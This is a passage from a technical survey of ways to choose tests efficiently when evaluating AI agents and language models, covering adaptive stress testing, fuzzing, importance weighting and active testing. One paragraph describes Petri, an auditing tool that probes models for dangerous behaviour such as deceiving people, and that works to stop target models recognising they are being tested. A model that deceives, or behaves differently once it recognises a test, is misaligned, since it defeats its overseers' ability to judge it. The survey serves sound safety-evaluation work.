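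A saving of 20 to 40% is much smaller than the 19-fold saving that Bramblett and colleagues found in Blocksworld. Much of the difference may be because some situations in Blocksworld are hard to reach, whereas an evaluator filling in a map can go straight to any point on it.

### Do similar descriptions have similar scores?

ACE relies on a model doing about equally well on capabilities with similar descriptions. To check the map, its developers compared the encoder's numbers for 20 capabilities from five areas and found that capabilities in the same area were closer together. This shows the encoder can recognise topics, but not that a model scores similarly on capabilities in the same area.

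The scores themselves give a mixed answer. These three pairs of capabilities sound closely related, although the map may not place every pair together:

| Capability | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by induction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proof by contradiction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Epsilon-delta proofs | 86% | 85% | 48% |
| Epsilon-delta limits | 58% | 41% | 18% |
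| Integral calculus | 81% | 87% | 70% |
| Lebesgue integration | 46% | 39% | 5% |

With about 109 tasks per capability, a score near 50% is typically off by about five percentage points, so gaps of 28 points or more are too large to be due to chance. Within algebra, o3-mini's scores ranged from 50% on exponential and logarithmic equations to 97% on abstract algebra. If the map put these two capabilities side by side, an evaluator who tested only one would misjudge the other.

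The pattern also varies between models. OpenAI's o1-mini did better on Lebesgue integration (69%) than on integral calculus (58%), while the three models in the table did better on integral calculus. It scored 1% on symmetric polynomials, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 48% and the others at least 83%. That low score may reflect how o1-mini presented its answers more than its ability with polynomials. The encoder uses only the descriptions, so it produces the same map for every model and cannot predict these differences.

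A similar problem arose with PCML's MiniGrid agent, which fetched the key more reliably from far away than from close by. In both cases, the evaluator's idea of which tests are alike did not match the agent's behaviour. An evaluator using ACE can at least check for this by setting aside some of the tested capabilities and predicting their scores from the rest. If the predictions are poor, a small reported variance around a test is no reason to skip it.

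### How well do language models choose questions?

An evaluator could do without the map and let a language model decide what to ask next based on the results so far. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models do this in a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A captain tries to sink ships hidden on a board of 64 squares, with up to 40 shots and 15 questions per game. Before each shot, the captain can ask a partner who sees the whole board a yes-or-no question, such as whether any ship touches the top row.

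On their own, the weaker models often asked questions that earlier answers had already settled. Such questions have an expected information gain of zero, and they made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, and the 42 human players rarely asked them.

To improve the questions, Grand and colleagues combined the language model with explicit inference. The language model proposes up to ten questions and translates each into a short program. A separate procedure keeps a large sample of boards that fit what the captain knows and runs every question on every board. If a share *p* of the boards gives the answer "yes", and the partner answers wrongly with probability *ε*, the expected information gain is

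$$\mathrm{EIG}=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon)$$

where *H_b* is the entropy of a yes-or-no result. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer the captain will hear, and the second is the part due to the partner's mistakes. With one wrong answer in ten, a question that splits the boards evenly is worth 0.53 bits, the most possible. A question that 90% of the boards answer with "yes" is worth only 0.21 bits. The captain asks whichever question scores highest. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, had already used this approach of sampling several questions and keeping the best.

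The selection step added up to 0.227 bits of information per question, reaching 94% of the maximum. It cut the share of worthless questions to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. But the two models did not make good use of the more informative answers, and their targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reward hitting ships without wasting shots, rose by less than 0.03.

Scores improved most when the sampled boards also determined where to shoot and when to stop asking. Llama-4-Scout's score then rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78, both above the 0.72 that GPT-5 reached by itself. Llama-4-Scout did this at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Explicitly selecting questions and shots did not significantly improve GPT-5's play, perhaps because the model was already reasoning in a similar way.

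This suggests having the language model propose queries when testing an agent, and using an explicit model to choose among them and interpret the results. This approach has two limits. The chosen question can be no better than the best of the ten proposals, and the procedure needs a way to generate possible boards, which Battleship's rules provide. For an unfamiliar agent, somebody has to supply a hypothesis space, which brings back the problem of choosing a vocabulary.

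### When the questioner believes its first guess

In Battleship, the player knows exactly which boards are possible. BBQ-Bench is closer to studying a black box. In this test, Wu, Zhang and Zhang gave language models 20 hidden functions to identify. The model chooses an input, sees the output and repeats this until it can predict the outputs for a set of test inputs or reaches the limit on rounds. Some functions take numbers, such as one that checks whether a number is prime, and others take strings of letters.

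Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 92.5%, and several models beat a group of 12 first-year students at MIT. Gemini 3 Pro identified the function 3*a* − 10*b* + 5*c* in three queries and a cubic in four, the minimum needed to determine their coefficients. For a function that returned 1 for numbers above 58, it detected that the output changed only once and then used binary search, which is also the best strategy for finding the robot's charge threshold.

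The failures were often due to settling on a hypothesis too soon. In one task, the function moved the alphabetically earliest letter in a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second earliest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. In those strings, a letter's position from the left is the same as its alphabetical rank, so every result also fitted the wrong rule that the shift depends on position. When GPT-4.1 tried an unsorted string late in the run, it did not notice that the result contradicted its rule.

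An algorithm that looks for queries that distinguish between hypotheses would have tried an unsorted string early, because no sorted string can distinguish the position rule from the rank rule. But it would need the rank rule among its hypotheses, and thinking of that rule is the hard part of the task.

More data did not always help GPT-4.1. Given only the examples supplied at the start, it guessed this function correctly in 13 of 200 attempts. Over ten full trials with queries, it was right in 4 of 182 chances to guess. Wu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1's notes were carrying false beliefs from round to round, so they ran ten more trials without passing the notes on. It was right in 1 of 219 chances, before it had made any queries. They conclude that the data themselves were distracting it. The evidence is weaker than the totals suggest because guesses within a trial share data and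 so are not independent. It also covers only one function and one fairly weak model.

The scores may also slightly overstate questioning skill, because the test inputs sometimes revealed the hidden function. GPT-5.1 identified that one function checked for the letters "ab" only after seeing how many of the test inputs contained them. The hidden functions are also deterministic, so a model never has to decide whether to repeat a query, as it would with an agent whose responses vary.

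Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and scores on BBQ-Bench had risen quickly over the preceding six months, so a current model would probably ask better questions. But an evaluator who relies on the model's judgement has no numerical estimate of the next test's value, and so no principled way to decide when to stop.

### Comparing an agent's own model with its environment

*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) uses targeted questions to train an agent that plays Atari-style video games. The agent uses written rules and a list of predictions about what each action will do, and a language model proposes edits to both. The agent's beliefs can be read directly, whereas Richens and colleagues had to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices.

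After each round of play, a program that Shindo and colleagues call the challenger reviews where the agent lost lives, which questions it got wrong and which of its predictions failed. It then writes two kinds of new tests. The first kind consists of plain-language questions about the game, such as what is dangerous or what would happen after a different move. To rule out lucky guesses, an answer counts only if something in the agent's explicit model supports it.

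The second kind, the world-model probe, starts from a saved point in the game. The system runs a short series of actions in the real game and uses the agent's world model to predict the result of the same actions. It then compares the predicted and actual score, lives and object movements. The actions may come from a stretch of play that went badly, from such a stretch with a few moves changed, or from a part of the model that is uncertain or inconsistent. In a game where a diver's oxygen runs out, a probe might replace the move towards the surface with another dive and check whether the model predicts the lost life.

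The scores, where 1 is perfect, show why changing the moves matters:

| Game | Agent's predictions, recorded play | Agent's predictions, altered moves | Decision tree, altered moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Seaquest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| King Kong | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The agent's model easily outperformed the best of three simpler alternatives, a decision tree trained on the same amount of data. But it was less accurate on altered moves than on recorded ones, so testing it only on recordings would have overstated how accurately it represented the game.

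The method keeps an edit to the agent if it improves the game score, the answers or the predictions without making any of the others much worse. When Shindo and colleagues later sped up the monkeys, the loss of oxygen or the bombs, the agent returned to 86% to 94% of its original score after further training, compared with 53% to 66% for an agent trained by PPO, a conventional reinforcement-learning method. The main experiments don't include a version with randomly chosen probes, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from aiming the probes at weak spots.

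An evaluator with a black-box agent could make the same comparison from a shared checkpoint by using a learned model, such as PCML's, in place of the agent's own. Choosing tests by past errors would need more care, because the evaluator would keep returning to places where the agent acts at random, like the corridor in the earlier example.

### Automated auditing tools

Tools that audit language models for dangerous behaviour currently choose their tests by judgement. A prominent one is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 after using it to test 14 models with 111 seed instructions. A seed instruction is a short, plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and talks to the target model. According to Anthropic, the auditor can invent tools for the target to use, make up their results, and roll the conversation back to try something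 else. Another model then scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria, such as whether the target deceived anyone.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop targets from recognising that they are being tested. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over its development in May 2026. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seed instructions, and users can add their own.

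The auditor adapts to what the target does, but a person decides which situations to explore. The auditor chooses what to try next by reading the conversation, as GPT-4.1 did with its strings of letters, so it could make the same mistake of repeating variations on one idea. Petri can already roll back a conversation, which provides much of the simulator access that an active-learning loop needs. To choose messages by expected information gain, it would also need explicit hypotheses about the target that predict different replies to the same message.

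## Choosing starting states to find failures or estimate performance, to October 2026

The best place to start a test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a cleaning robot can begin the night in one of three situations, and the evaluator can afford one more run:

| Starting state | Share of nights | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| In the hallway | 99% | cleans in 90 of 100 runs |
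| In the attic | 0.9% | untested |
| Beside the stairs | 0.1% | falls in 4 of 10 runs |

To describe the robot's behaviour everywhere, the evaluator should start it in the attic, where it could do anything. PCML's rule of favouring states with few recorded transitions would lead to the same choice. To see a failure, the evaluator should start it beside the stairs. To estimate how often the robot will clean on an average night, the evaluator should start it in the hallway again, because the estimate of 90% success there is still typically off by three percentage points, whereas the attic can change the overall average by less than one.

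*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) pursues only the first of these aims. Its algorithm starts from a state the user picks and changes one variable at a time to find the connected region of states in which the agent's action stays the same. In a taxi game, when a fully trained agent beside a passenger chose to pick the passenger up, the region had only three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. When the agent was driving south to fetch a passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained agent in the same position drove the wrong way, and any single change altered its action. The algorithm includes states that the taxi could never reach from where it is, which is fine for a description but would distort an estimate of how often the taxi goes wrong in use.

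### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. Each search takes a starting state from a statistical model of US air traffic and keeps it fixed. It then chooses what happens next, such as when each pilot turns or changes height, and receives a reward:

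$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of event *x* in state *s*, *d* is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and *R_E* is a fixed bonus. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favours the most likely of the sequences that end in failure. The penalty *d* guides the search before it has found any failure, because it can build on the runs in which the aircraft came closest to each other.

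Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, as Bramblett and colleagues later did for PCML. Unlike PCML's search, theirs ran the actual software under test, about 2,000 times for each starting state. It found a near-collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) from 18 of 100 starting states. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and none got out of the way. The developers already knew about this fault and were addressing it.

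The same method can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that happened under only one of them. Of 27,000 sequences in each direction, 28 led to a near-collision only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. Each of these sequences is in effect a distinguishing query, except that it separates two real systems instead of two descriptions of one system.

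### Learning from weaker agents where to look

A measure such as the distance between aircraft helps only if failures have warning signs. The robot described earlier, with one bad starting state in 1,000, had none, so choosing tests cleverly was no better than choosing them at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often, as a guide to where it would fail.

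One of their agents controlled a simulated human body that had to stay standing. From random starting postures, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. An evaluator would need over 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took. But the training records already contained many falls by weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues used them to train a predictor of the chance of failure from each start. They explain why this can work with a simple case in which that chance is a product:

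$$f(x,\theta)=g(x)\,h(\theta)$$

Here *g* depends only on the starting state *x*, and *h* only on the version of the agent, *θ*. If an early version falls 1,000 times as often as the final one, the evaluator learns which postures are risky about 1,000 times faster. The predicted fall rates for the final agent may still be wrong, but the search only requires ranking the postures by risk.

To find a failure, the evaluator draws a batch of ordinary starting states, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with new batches. Drawing new batches makes the search less dependent on any one prediction, though repeatedly testing the single riskiest start would be fastest if the predictions were perfect.

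Across five agents, the search took a median of 33 runs to make the humanoid fall. In a driving simulator, it took five runs to make a car hit a wall, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Even counting the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the humanoid search was 61 times faster than random testing. A simpler method, which retested the starts that had caused failures in training, took about 10,000 runs with the humanoid. One agent no longer fell from any of those starts but still fell from others.

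The method assumes that old and new versions fail in related ways. If further training teaches a robot to avoid the stairs but also to drive into the fireplace, an evaluator guided by its old falls will look in the wrong place.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, let the stand-in be any related system that is easier to run, such as a rougher simulator. Because some of its failures won't occur in the real target, their method corrects the predictions with a small number of tests on the target. It narrows the candidates to scenarios unlike those already tested, then picks from the ones with a high predicted risk. In tests on driving, robot arms and a four-legged robot, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other active-learning methods.

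### MDPFuzz and its replication

Fuzzing is a technique from software testing that feeds a program many slightly altered inputs to make it crash. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to agents, with a starting state as the input. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states and favours those where a small change makes a large difference to the agent's score. It alters one, runs the agent, and adds the altered state to the pool in either of two cases:

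- The agent scored lower than it did from the original state.
- The agent passed through a series of states unlike those in earlier runs.

The second rule, coverage guidance, uses a statistical model of the states seen so far. Pang and colleagues reported finding more failures with it.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, compared MDPFuzz with the same fuzzer without coverage guidance. They found serious errors in the original code. In one problem, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states, so many later tests started with the task already failed or finished. After they fixed the errors, the fuzzer without coverage guidance found more failures in three of the four original problems.

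They then rewrote both versions from scratch, added three more problems and a comparison with random testing, and gave each method 5,000 tests. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven problems, which supports the original claim that fuzzing finds failures. The results did not support the claim about coverage guidance, because the simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures in every problem, including 175% more in one about aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in a driving simulator. Coverage guidance also more than doubled the running time in every problem except the driving simulator. Changing its settings didn't help.

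In the seventh problem, landing a spacecraft, all three methods did equally well. The agent failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. These failing states were clustered together, so altering one should have led to more failures. Mazouni and colleagues leave open why it did not.

A starting state that leads to unfamiliar states is useful for describing an agent, but the agent may handle those states well. Parashar and colleagues also look for unfamiliar scenarios, but they test only those with a high predicted risk, which may be why novelty was more useful in their method.

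### Why a search's failure rate is not a deployment rate

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the errors after 1,000 training runs.

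Both tests used the same software and scenario. The 94.6% measures how good the search had become at causing collisions. The 2,000 random runs show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate under random errors is below about 0.15%. This is not the rate on real roads, because Warner and colleagues deliberately made the random errors as large as a safety requirement might allow.

Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly. A second method, DiFS, caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied and involved much more likely errors. In four of its nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the crash. A collision count therefore includes some crashes that better last-moment planning could not have prevented.

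An evaluator can sometimes recover the real rate by importance weighting, which counts each result according to how much more or less often its starting state occurs in use than in the tests:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the probability of starting state *x* in use, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the tests.

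Suppose the cleaning robot falls 40% of the time when it starts beside the stairs and never when it starts anywhere else. It starts there on 0.1% of nights, so it falls on one night in 2,500. If an evaluator chose starting states as often as they occur in ordinary use, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no falls in 1,000 runs. If 500 of the 1,000 runs start beside the stairs, about 200 end in a fall, a raw failure rate of 20%. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each fall by the start's frequency in ordinary use divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 200 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500, and is typically off by about 5%. An evaluator would need more than 800,000 ordinary runs to get the same accuracy.

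Weighting doesn't work if the tests leave out a situation in which the agent fails. If the robot also falls through the attic hatch but the evaluator never starts it in the attic, the estimate will be too low however many runs it includes. If one test in 10,000 starts there, a single fall counts as 90 falls, so the estimate will depend heavily on whether that fall happens. The evaluator therefore can't use every test on the riskiest start. Uesato and colleagues show that it is best to test each start in proportion to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*), where *f* is its chance of failure. If two starts are equally common and one is 100 times as risky, the riskier one should get ten times as many tests.

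Estimating a failure rate reduces the number of runs by less than searching for one failure does, because the tests must cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000 to be 95% confident that the estimated rate was within a factor of three of the true one. In the driving simulator, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because it found no failures in any of those, but the weighted tests identified one that was more than three times as reliable.

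*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a similar method for language models. The method limits the weights by mixing some ordinary inputs with those likely to cause failures. If a tenth of the tests come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed ten. Such methods matter more as use grows. With over a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

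This correction does not work for the 18% from the aircraft searches, because that figure is a percentage of searches, and each search kept the best of about 2,000 runs. In simulations of about six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in fewer than two of every 10,000 encounters.

### Filling the gaps in old logs

An evaluator who wants to estimate a new agent's average score often already has logs of an older agent or a human doing the same job. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) presents CAD, a method that combines these logs with a limited number of new runs, called probes, to estimate that average.

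CAD applies weights to pairs of a state and an action. Suppose a robot repeatedly comes to a rug and either drives round it or over it. The new robot will do each half the time, but the old one drove round it 90% of the time. The old robot's results for driving over the rug therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one unlucky run can distort the estimate. Li and colleagues measure this problem by the mismatch

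$$\Psi(q)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where *d*(*s*, *a*) is the share of the new agent's visits that go to each pair, and *q*(*s*, *a*) is the pair's share in the data. The minimum is 1, when the two match exactly. For the old robot's logs, it is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.9}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.1}=2.78$$

If the evaluator adds an equal number of probes that drive round the rug 10% of the time and over it 90% of the time, the combined shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and the mismatch falls to 1. If the probes had copied the new robot, the shares would have been 0.7 and 0.3 and the mismatch 1.19. The best probes therefore behave differently from the new robot, because they make up for the logs having too few drives over the rug.

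Li and colleagues proved a limit on the mean squared error that is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs. By this measure, an evaluator using the old logs alone would need 2.78 times as many runs as one with perfectly matched data. If the old robot had never driven over the rug, the mismatch would be infinite, and more logs would not help, however many were collected.

Probes can't always fix the problem. If they make up only a tenth of the data, drives round the rug in the logs already account for 81% of all visits, which is too many. Even if every probe drives over the rug, the mismatch is 1.62.

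The probes must also be able to reach the states they are meant to visit. CAD enforces this with a condition on *v*(*s*), the planned share of visits to each state *s*:

$$v(s)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{r,b}v(r,b)\,T(r,b\to s)$$

The first term on the right counts runs that start in *s*, which happens with probability *p*₀(*s*). The second counts arrivals from one step earlier, where *v*(*r*, *b*) is the share of visits in which the probe takes action *b* in state *r*, and the transition probability *T* is the chance that this action leads to *s*. The discount *γ* makes later steps count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, the first step of a long run has 10% of the total weight. If every run starts in the kitchen and the rug is one move away, at most 90% of a probe's weighted visits can be at the rug. If the rug is two moves away, the maximum is 81%.

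CAD's probes begin in the same mix of starting states as the logs, and CAD chooses only how they act from there. PCML requires a simulator that can return to any visited state. An evaluator with such a simulator could start some probes at the rug instead of having them travel there first.

CAD is not given the transition probabilities or the states the new agent will visit, so it estimates both from the logs, plans some probes, runs them, and updates the estimates. Li and colleagues used three such rounds.

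CAD is only partly black-box because it needs to know the probability with which the agent chooses each action in each state. A developer can often read these probabilities from the agent's software, but an outside tester usually can't. CAD also chooses the actions during probes, so the probes show how the environment responds to actions, not what the agent does. They therefore won't reveal errors in the supplied probabilities, such as those that arise when an update changes the agent's behavior.

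### How well the probes worked

Li and colleagues compared CAD with three alternatives: the logs alone, partly random probes, and probes that let the new agent act for itself. They tested a small grid with a wall in the way, a spacecraft-landing game called LunarLander, and a driving agent in a simulator based on real traffic recorded by Waymo. The typical errors (root-mean-square) in the estimated score were as follows:

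| Test | Logs | Probes | Logs alone | Random probes | New agent as probe | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 100 | 2.97 | 1.57 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 20 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
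| Waymo | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The true score in Gridworld was 3.02, and an estimate from the logs alone was about as far off as a guess of zero. Five CAD probes removed nine-tenths of that error. CAD's advantage over running the new agent itself was greatest with few probes, and it almost disappeared with many probes in Gridworld and the Waymo test. With 500 logs and 100 probes in the Waymo test, running the new agent itself gave a slightly better estimate than CAD, though the difference was within the margin of error. In LunarLander, CAD remained clearly more accurate, but its error with 200 probes was still about a third of the true score of 14.

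Li and colleagues did not test the simplest option, which is to run the new agent and average its scores without using the logs. This needs neither a model of the environment nor the agent's action probabilities. They weighted even the new agent's own runs together with the logs, so some of the error in that column may come from the weights. Without a simple average for comparison, an evaluator who can safely run the new agent 100 times can't tell whether CAD improves the estimate enough to justify the extra work.

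The score in the Waymo test also mainly reflects the first moments of each run. The simulator penalizes the car at each tenth-of-a-second step when it is off the road or overlaps another object, and the discount of 0.9 applies at every step. A collision three seconds into the run therefore counts only 4% as much as one at the start.

CAD concentrates its probes on what the new agent does often, so few of them test for rare accidents. Li and colleagues leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work. However, *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that choosing tests for their difficulty usually makes estimates of an agent's success rate less accurate.

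## Choosing tasks from a fixed benchmark, to November 2026

An evaluator who keeps a fixed task suite can still choose which tasks to run. If 50 of 500 tasks are enough to estimate an agent's score, testing costs a tenth as much, and the evaluator can still compare the result with older scores on all 500. The simplest method is to draw the 50 at random. Several others are meant to improve on this by predicting which tasks will be informative, usually from other models' results. When they work, they typically save another 15% to 33% of the runs, much less than sampling alone saves.

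### Active testing

Jannik Kossen and three colleagues introduced active testing in 2021 for evaluators who have many questions but can get correct answers to only a few. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 questions for a medical model but only enough of a doctor's time to answer 100. The evaluator trains a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct answers. Both models answer every question, and the evaluator is more likely to send the doctor a question if the models disagree on it. The medical model is more likely to be wrong on those questions, so the evaluator learns more about its total error from the doctor's answers.

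The chosen questions are harder than average, so a plain average of the results would make the model look worse than it is. The evaluator corrects this by importance weighting, adjusted for the fact that nobody asks the same question twice. The weight of the *m*-th question is

$$w_m=1+\frac{(N-M)(1-r_m)}{(N-m)\,r_m}$$

where *N* is the number of questions available, *M* is the number the evaluator can afford, and *r_m* is that question's chance of being picked at that point, divided by the average chance of the questions still left. If the evaluator picks at random, every weight is 1. With 100 questions and a budget of ten, a first question that was five times as likely as average to come up counts 0.27 times, and one that was a fifth as likely counts 4.6 times.

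The original method retrained the surrogate after every answer, which is too slow for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model as the surrogate, gave it a few labelled examples in its prompt, and never updated it. They tested this on four sets of sentences to classify, such as positive or negative film reviews. In the median case, the squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random questions. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. Choosing questions by the surrogate's uncertainty also worked, so the model under test had to answer only the chosen questions.

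An evaluator could also use the surrogate to fill in the results of untested questions, as ACE does for untested topics. Berrada and colleagues found that this was usually less accurate, because the surrogate's mistakes then directly affect the score.

Active testing can fail when some of the labels are wrong. With the larger surrogate, it did poorly at testing one version of the 70-billion-parameter model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the largest errors for that model were mislabelled. Removing the reviews with large errors solved the problem. The surrogate and the tested model are probably both confident about a mislabelled review, so the evaluator seldom picks it, but when it does, the review's large error is multiplied by a large weight.

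Running an agent usually takes more resources than checking its result, because many benchmarks already have a program that does the checking. Berrada and colleagues also tested the case where the answers are known and the aim is to run the model less. They favoured questions that the surrogate got wrong. This beat random choice on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the other.

### Dividing the runs between groups of tasks

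Another approach is to sort the tasks into groups and decide how many to run from each. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best division in 1934. The number of runs *n_h* in group *h* should be proportional to

$$N_h\sigma_h,\qquad \sigma_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where *N_h* is the number of tasks in the group and *p_h* is the agent's pass rate there. The standard deviation *σ_h* is largest when the agent passes half the tasks, and it is zero when the agent passes all or none of them.

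Suppose a large benchmark has two equal groups, and the agent passes 50% of the tasks in the first and 99% in the second. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so about 83% of the runs should go to the first group. With 100 runs, the typical error in the overall score is as follows:

| How the evaluator picks the tasks | Runs in the first group | Runs in the second group | Typical error (percentage points) |
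|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole benchmark | about 50 | about 50 | 4.4 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 3.6 |
| Neyman allocation | 83 | 17 | 3.0 |
| Neyman allocation with the groups mixed up | 17 | 83 | 6.1 |

Neyman allocation gives 31% less variance than the even split, so 69 runs give the same accuracy as 100 evenly split ones. But the even split gives 32% less variance than random choice, so half of the benefit comes just from having the groups. If the evaluator is wrong about which group is uncertain, the variance is almost three times that of the even split.

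The evaluator does not know the pass rates in advance, so the division has to rely on a guess. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets this guess from a cheaper model, which answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups according to how much the answers vary. The formula replaces the pass rate with the share of answers that match the most common one.

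A cheap model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every group's standard deviation. No task can then be more than 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as any other. If the cheap model's agreement rates in the example above were 50% and 99%, the split would be about 60 to 40. That split would reduce the variance by only 15%, but it would raise it by only 23% if the groups were mixed up.

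They tested this on four benchmarks, three of text questions and one of questions about images. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labelled answers than random choice to reach the same accuracy, averaging 23% fewer. When GPT-5.4 Nano guided the testing of GPT-5.4 on a set of difficult science questions, for example, 22 labels gave the same accuracy as 30 chosen at random. Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the method would do on one benchmark if the evaluator knew the true standard deviations. It would still have 83% of the squared error of random choice, compared with 84% for the actual method, so a better division of the runs would hardly help. The remaining error comes from differences between tasks in the same group, which the cheap model did not predict.

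This method is much better suited to saving expert labels than agent runs. On one benchmark, it reduced the number of labels from 200 to 144, but the cheap model first had to produce 30,000 answers. This is worthwhile if an expert charges for each label. Saving 56 agent runs instead would be worthwhile only if each of the cheap model's answers cost less than a five-hundredth of a run.

### Does reweighting work for generated answers?

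Liu and colleagues also tried the weights from active testing on models that write out full answers, but the weights did no better than choosing questions at random. The cheap model was often confident on questions where the model under test was not. The evaluator seldom picked such questions, so they had very large weights when it did, and a few of them could dominate the estimate.

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) got better results with the same kind of weights by changing the questions. They took multiple-choice questions about medicine and science and turned the option that the model ranked second most likely into a statement for the model to judge true or false. All the questions then had the same two possible answers, which made the model's uncertainty easier to compare between them. The best of their nine selection rules had about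 40% less error than random choice, averaged over three datasets.

However, choosing questions by the model's raw uncertainty gave almost twice the error of choosing at random. The better rule gave uncertainty extra weight to try to correct for overconfidence. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B on all three datasets, and the 40% is for the rule that did best on those datasets. An evaluator who had to pick a rule in advance could easily have chosen one that was worse than random.

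### Ranking several agents

An evaluator who only needs to know which agents are best can choose tasks that help rank them. Lanctot and colleagues tested algorithms that pick a task and two agents in each round, and measured how quickly the rankings became accurate.

Their error measure combines two kinds of mistake. If there are *m* agents and the evaluator cares about the best *k*, the error is

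$$\alpha\,I+(1-\alpha)\,K,\qquad \alpha=\frac{m-k}{m-1}$$

Here *I* is the share of the true top *k* missing from the algorithm's top *k*, and *K* is the share of pairs among the true top *k* that the algorithm puts in the wrong order. With eight agents and a top three, swapping first and second place gives an error of 0.10. Ranking one of the true top three too low to make the top three, while keeping all three in the right order, gives 0.24. Lanctot and colleagues averaged this error over all the rounds, so an algorithm that finds the right ranking early scores better than one that finds it late.

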